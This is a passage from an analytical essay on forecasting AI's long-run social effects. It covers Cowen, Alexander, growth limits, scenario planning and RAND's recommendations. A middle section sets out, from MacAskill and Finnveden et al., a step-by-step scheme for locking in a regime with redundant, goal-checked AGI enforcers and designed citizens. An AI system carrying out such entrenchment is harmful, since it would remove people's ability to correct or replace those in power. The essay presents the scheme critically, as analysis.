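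An obvious objection to Cowen's practical conclusion is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't possible, because the calm period is ending anyway, but people can still decide whether they get something in return. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because he expects immense benefits from cheaper intelligence, including help against other threats to humanity. He also thinks AI could extend American leadership, that waiting would give China more influence over how AI develops, and that international cooperation isn't realistic.

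Cowen gives this step a better foundation in an earlier paper, *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He accepts that we know almost nothing about the long-run effects of our actions. Stopping at a traffic light delays other drivers slightly, which can change when they conceive children and therefore who is born, and a few of those people may change history. Yet he argues that we should obviously stop a terrorist from exploding a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though saving the city might lead to the birth of another Hitler. The short-run benefit is enormous, and we have no reason to think the unknown effects would cancel it. A supporter of AI could likewise argue that new medicines are a large benefit we can foresee, while the distant effects could be good or bad.

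But Cowen's example is about preventing a disaster, so if AI might cause a catastrophe in the next few decades, the same principle is a reason for caution. Applying it means comparing foreseeable benefits with foreseeable dangers, which requires the detailed arguments about AI risk that Cowen advises people to avoid.

### Alexander's reply

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions.

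Base rates can't settle how likely AI is to kill all of humanity, as Alexander's opposing counts of inventions and successor species showed. On the first reading, we should keep a very low estimate unless we have strong evidence, because things rarely kill all of humanity. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the fact that no such ship had come before.

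The second reading is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes of AI, so its probability is about 1%. By the same reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more harmless stories about its crew, without learning anything about the ship. The crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or might have died long ago. The possible stories also needn't be equally likely.

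The third view is that we should treat the risk of AI killing everyone as zero because nobody has proved that it will. Alexander compares this with doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when there was also no evidence that it didn't.

He complains that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33% (his own estimate of the risk), and asks Cowen to give a number. He adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This rule has the same weakness as the argument from a hundred outcomes. A person who knows nothing about AI could give extinction 50% by dividing the future into extinction and survival, or 33% by dividing it into extinction, survival with people in control and survival without people in control. She has no reason to prefer either division, so a useful probability has to come from evidence.

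Alexander's label fits what Cowen wrote about extinction better than his whole case. Cowen expected a great deal of harmful disruption, and he favored going ahead because of AI's benefits and the lack of a stable alternative.

### What uncertainty does and doesn't justify

Cowen's premise is mostly right about detailed social effects over generations, for reasons that include Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge. But it is too strong if it means that no one can foresee anything, since Oliver Evans foresaw fast travel between cities and the Chicago scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race. Cowen also makes a long-run forecast himself when he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably.

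Cowen's conclusion needs further premises: that radical change will come whatever the United States does, that delay would mostly help China, and that governments won't cooperate. Each could be true, but they are forecasts about politics over the next decade or two, so radical agnosticism can't support them. Someone who doubts them can accept everything Cowen says about the printing press and still want to slow AI down.

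A simple calculation shows why uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side. Let p be the probability that AI turns out well, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't, both compared with holding back. Going ahead has the higher expected value if

p > L / (G + L)

p has to be above 90% if the possible loss is nine times the gain, but only above 10% if the gain is nine times the loss. Someone who doesn't know p, G or L has no reason to prefer speed or delay.

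Uncertainty can be a reason to delay when people would learn something by waiting and couldn't undo the decision to go ahead. Suppose AI is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 100. Going ahead now has an expected value of zero. Suppose instead that people wait five years, which loses them 10, and learn whether AI will turn out well. They can then go ahead only if it will, which raises the expected value to 40. If they learn nothing, they have still lost the 10. And if a rival builds the same system in the meantime, they may suffer the loss of 100 anyway.

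### Physical limits and persistent trends

A forecaster may still be able to foresee some broad features of the long run. For example, physics rules out some futures. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years, and the waste heat would have made the planet uninhabitable before then.

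At that pace, energy use would grow only about tenfold in a century, so the limit hardly matters over that period. It matters much more for forecasts of explosive growth. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the growth rate Aschenbrenner gives for the economy, it would reach the same limit in 33 years. Economic growth that fast could last for generations only if people got far more output from each unit of energy or moved industry into space.

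Trends that have lasted for decades can also support a forecast of how large AI's effect will be. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* compares computers' abilities at 25-year intervals. In 1950 computers could not play a decent game of draughts. By 1975 experimental systems showed some ability in medical diagnosis. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2025 AI could discuss literature and outperform elite competitors in programming contests. The essay, whose author is often taken for an AI sceptic, argues that another 50 years of such progress would probably produce machines that can do nearly everything people can.

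The paper accepts that regulation and other obstacles will slow AI for a while, but argues that very capable machines would eventually find ways around them. In its illustration, ten thousand robots land in 2055 on the asteroid Ceres, where they need no planning permission and threaten no human jobs. Their number doubles every year for a decade, then every six months, and reaches ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, since 30 doublings multiply a number by about a billion, but the assumption that nothing interrupts them is harder to accept.

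The essay also relies on a graph in which world output grows at an ever faster rate over two thousand years. One reader replied that on a logarithmic scale the line since 1950 is roughly straight, which means the growth rate has been roughly constant. Even if the essay is right, it predicts a very large change without predicting what the change will be. Its author admits to going "mindblind" when trying to picture the result.

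### How AI could make the future more stable

A different argument is that AI could remove some causes of unpredictability. Forecasts over generations fail partly because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, and inventions upset old arrangements. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that these sources of change may weaken or disappear after AGI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot.

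MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines a feature of society as becoming locked in at a given moment if its long-run state was notably uncertain until then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society can still change. For example, it may go through booms and recessions for centuries while the same group's values govern it.

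The mechanism works as follows. Suppose a dominant country, a company or a world government wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI power to enforce the constitution, either directly or through police and military systems that obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
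4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still have the same goal.

Human institutions can't consult their founders once they have died. Judges today disagree about what the framers of the American constitution meant, but they can't ask James Madison. An AGI's exact state can be stored and run again centuries later to answer such questions.

Copying the AGI makes its accidental loss very unlikely. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and someone replaces any that are lost, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. Small reductions in yearly political risk also add up. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of surviving a century. If AI enforcement cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the chance of surviving would be 99%. But copying doesn't protect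 against a shared flaw. If the AGI's interpretation of the constitution was wrong from the start, every copy would enforce the same mistake.

MacAskill adds several other ways in which people could keep control of the future:

- **Long lives.** Leaders could stay in power indefinitely if medicine stopped ageing, or if they could copy their minds into computers. He imagines Stalin filling the army and police with copies of himself.
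- **Designed successors.** Most future minds may be AI systems whose values people choose. A dictator would hardly need surveillance if citizens had been designed never to rebel.
- **Fewer surprises.** Once people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new technology will arrive to upset the existing order. Better forecasts would help rulers to avoid mistakes.
- **Less competition.** One power might dominate the world, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

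None of this needs to be available from the beginning. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 66% chance of surviving the first four, which last 150 years in total, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. But if the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

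MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, though he thinks lasting effects from events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely. Much depends on whether AI systems can reliably keep a complex goal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and on whether the people a new order would exclude can stop it while they still have some power. Karnofsky has also argued that this century could determine the very long run, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called lock-in a weak point of his case and his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

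In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a reason not to call any lock-in permanent, but it doesn't affect a forecast for 2100.

### Why lock-in wouldn't help a forecaster today

The main difficulty for forecasters is that they can know lock-in is possible without knowing which state will be locked in. The result might depend on which country leads in AI, who controls the leading company, and what they want at the time. These are the kinds of human choices that make long-run forecasts unreliable.

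MacAskill's own estimate illustrates this. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to shrink by about a third this century. More than half of that reduction comes from events other than human extinction or AI taking control. Statisticians divide today's variance into two parts:

variance today = expected variance left in 2100 + variance due to events before 2100

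If events before 2100 account for a third of the variance, a forecaster in 2100 will face the remaining two-thirds. Her typical error will be only about 18% smaller than today's, because typical error is the square root of the variance. A forecaster in 2026 faces all the uncertainty because she doesn't know how those events will turn out, like someone guessing the width of Britain's railway tracks before 1846.

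Knowing about lock-in may still be useful, because it suggests which decisions deserve the most care. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's follow-up, discusses actions such as keeping options open and making early commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty on AI that expires after 20 years would let people correct a mistake they had not foreseen.

### Assumptions about time and technological change

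People who study the same AI systems often disagree about whether trends will continue or society will settle into a fixed state. Fisher and Severini think this disagreement comes largely from different beliefs about history. They contrast skeptics with "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, and weak ones only likely. They say the two sides differ over whether a machine can be intelligent, which period of history to learn from, and what shape technological change takes.

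Whether AI truly understands what it does matters less for predicting its social effects than for philosophy. If an AI system can do an accountant's work, it will affect accountants whether or not it truly understands tax law.

The period researchers choose to study strongly affects their methods. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws one curve of accelerating change from the Big Bang through the origin of life to the 2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. Acemoglu looks ten years ahead and uses ordinary economic data. Fisher and Severini point out that researchers who study such different periods share almost no methods or terms, so they have trouble settling their arguments.

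Long trends can mislead badly. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but thinks new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis, whose forecast of internet use was too low, thinks progress as a whole also levels off. Early data can't settle this, because on a standard S-curve a technology still grows at 99% of its exponential rate when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, and at 90% when it has reached 10%. Most of the forecast period may be over by the time the slowdown is obvious.

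Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that overcome them, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates without limit if innovations outpace bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini consider such questions beyond scientific proof, but researchers can at least collect evidence on which world we live in. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress constant. If AI increases effective research effort much faster than this for many years, and discoveries increase with it, the case for stagnation weakens.

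Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in transformation can help bring it about. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because there was so much to gain. If AGI becomes inevitable, Fisher and Severini think it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They don't measure this effect, but it fits Altman's reason for wanting a rival to Google. It also fits Cowen's appeal to competition with China, since each country has a reason to go ahead if it believes the other will.

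They hope that more doubt about AGI would give governments room to influence how the technology develops. It might, but Cowen's essay shows that someone can doubt every long-run prediction and still want to move quickly.

### Planning without a single forecast

Planners who can't rely on one forecast can ask the narrower question of what would happen under each available policy. These conditional forecasts are often more useful than an overall probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless it also knows whether its own actions would change that figure.

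Such forecasts need to state what a policy would cause, which is harder to estimate than what tends to accompany it. For example, if parliaments usually ban AI systems after serious accidents, futures with a ban will contain more accidents than futures without one, even if bans prevent accidents.

Planners can then test each policy against several scenarios and look for one that gives acceptable results in all of them. Suppose a government must decide whether to build a support system for displaced workers now or wait until it sees job losses. The table uses the probabilities that economists gave Karger and colleagues for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better.

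| Policy | Slow AI (39%) | Moderate AI (47%) | Rapid AI (14%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 90 | 20 | 84.1 | 40 |
| Build now | 88 | 84 | 60 | 82.2 | 12 |

Waiting has a slightly higher expected value, which is the average of a policy's scores weighted by their probabilities. Regret is the difference between a policy's score in some future and the best score available in that future. The maximum regret is 40 points for waiting and 12 for building now, so a government that wants the smallest maximum regret should build now.

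The first method depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the chance of rapid AI were 18% instead of 14%, and the other two probabilities stayed in the same ratio, the two policies would have nearly equal expected values. Above 18%, building now would be better. Forecasts of AI have recently moved by much more than four percentage points within a few months.

Minimising regret avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, but then a future with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one. Adding a bad option can also change the choice. Suppose an official proposes subsidising rapid adoption of AI, with scores of 130, 60 and 0. This is the worst policy by both measures, but it raises the best available score for slow AI to 130. The largest regret from building now becomes 42, so waiting becomes the choice instead.

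Signposts can sometimes improve on both policies. A signpost is an observable event that planners agree in advance to treat as a reason to reconsider. The government could pass the law and prepare the offices now, then start payments when unemployment in exposed occupations reaches a chosen level. If this plan scored 97, 88 and 50, its expected value would be 86.2 and its largest regret, compared with the original two policies, would be 10, so it would beat them both.

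This depends on noticing the signpost in time. If the warning comes too late, the score under rapid AI might be only 17, and the expected value would fall to 81.6. The signpost would have to work in at least 55% of the futures with rapid AI to have a higher expected value than waiting.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND's 2026 review applies this approach to AGI. Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first three concern how governments should use forecasts: prepare for a range of scenarios instead of one date, set clear triggers for reassessing plans, and ask forecasters how the results would change under different policies. The other five would improve the forecasts themselves:

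- bring in more methods and disciplines, including historians of technology
- have independent groups test influential forecasting models
- pay for continuing tests of AI capabilities outside the leading companies
- build monitoring that works faster than annual reviews
- track how much of AI research AI systems are doing

They distinguish policies by what should trigger them. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do, even before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Policies for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages. But governments need years to create retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, so they should start before the losses occur. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever timeline people expect.

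Two of their suggested triggers are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about what it means once AI crosses it.

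This warning is sensible, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore, particularly if acting on it would be expensive. An automatic trigger, however, may force the wrong response. A government could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand who must review the evidence and how soon they must publish a decision.

Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that almost any amount of spending could be justified by the common argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors or prevent useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost this way. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that would be valuable on any timetable, such as technical expertise within government and the ability to test AI systems.

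Some of the measures they treat as safe on any timetable are more controversial than this suggests, including continuous support for American AI research and infrastructure. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is itself the main danger would expect that policy to do badly in the futures that worry her most. Whether a policy does well in every scenario depends on which scenarios planners include and what they value.

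Planners also can't test a policy against a future nobody has imagined. General skills and spare resources may help with surprises, but planners can't tell from a list of scenarios how much of either is enough.

Adjusting plans as evidence arrives takes time, too. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI comes within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, many of their preparations won't be ready. They think governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can finish quickly. If an early decision about AI locked in a set of rulers or values, later signposts would be of little use, because people could recognize the mistake but not correct it.
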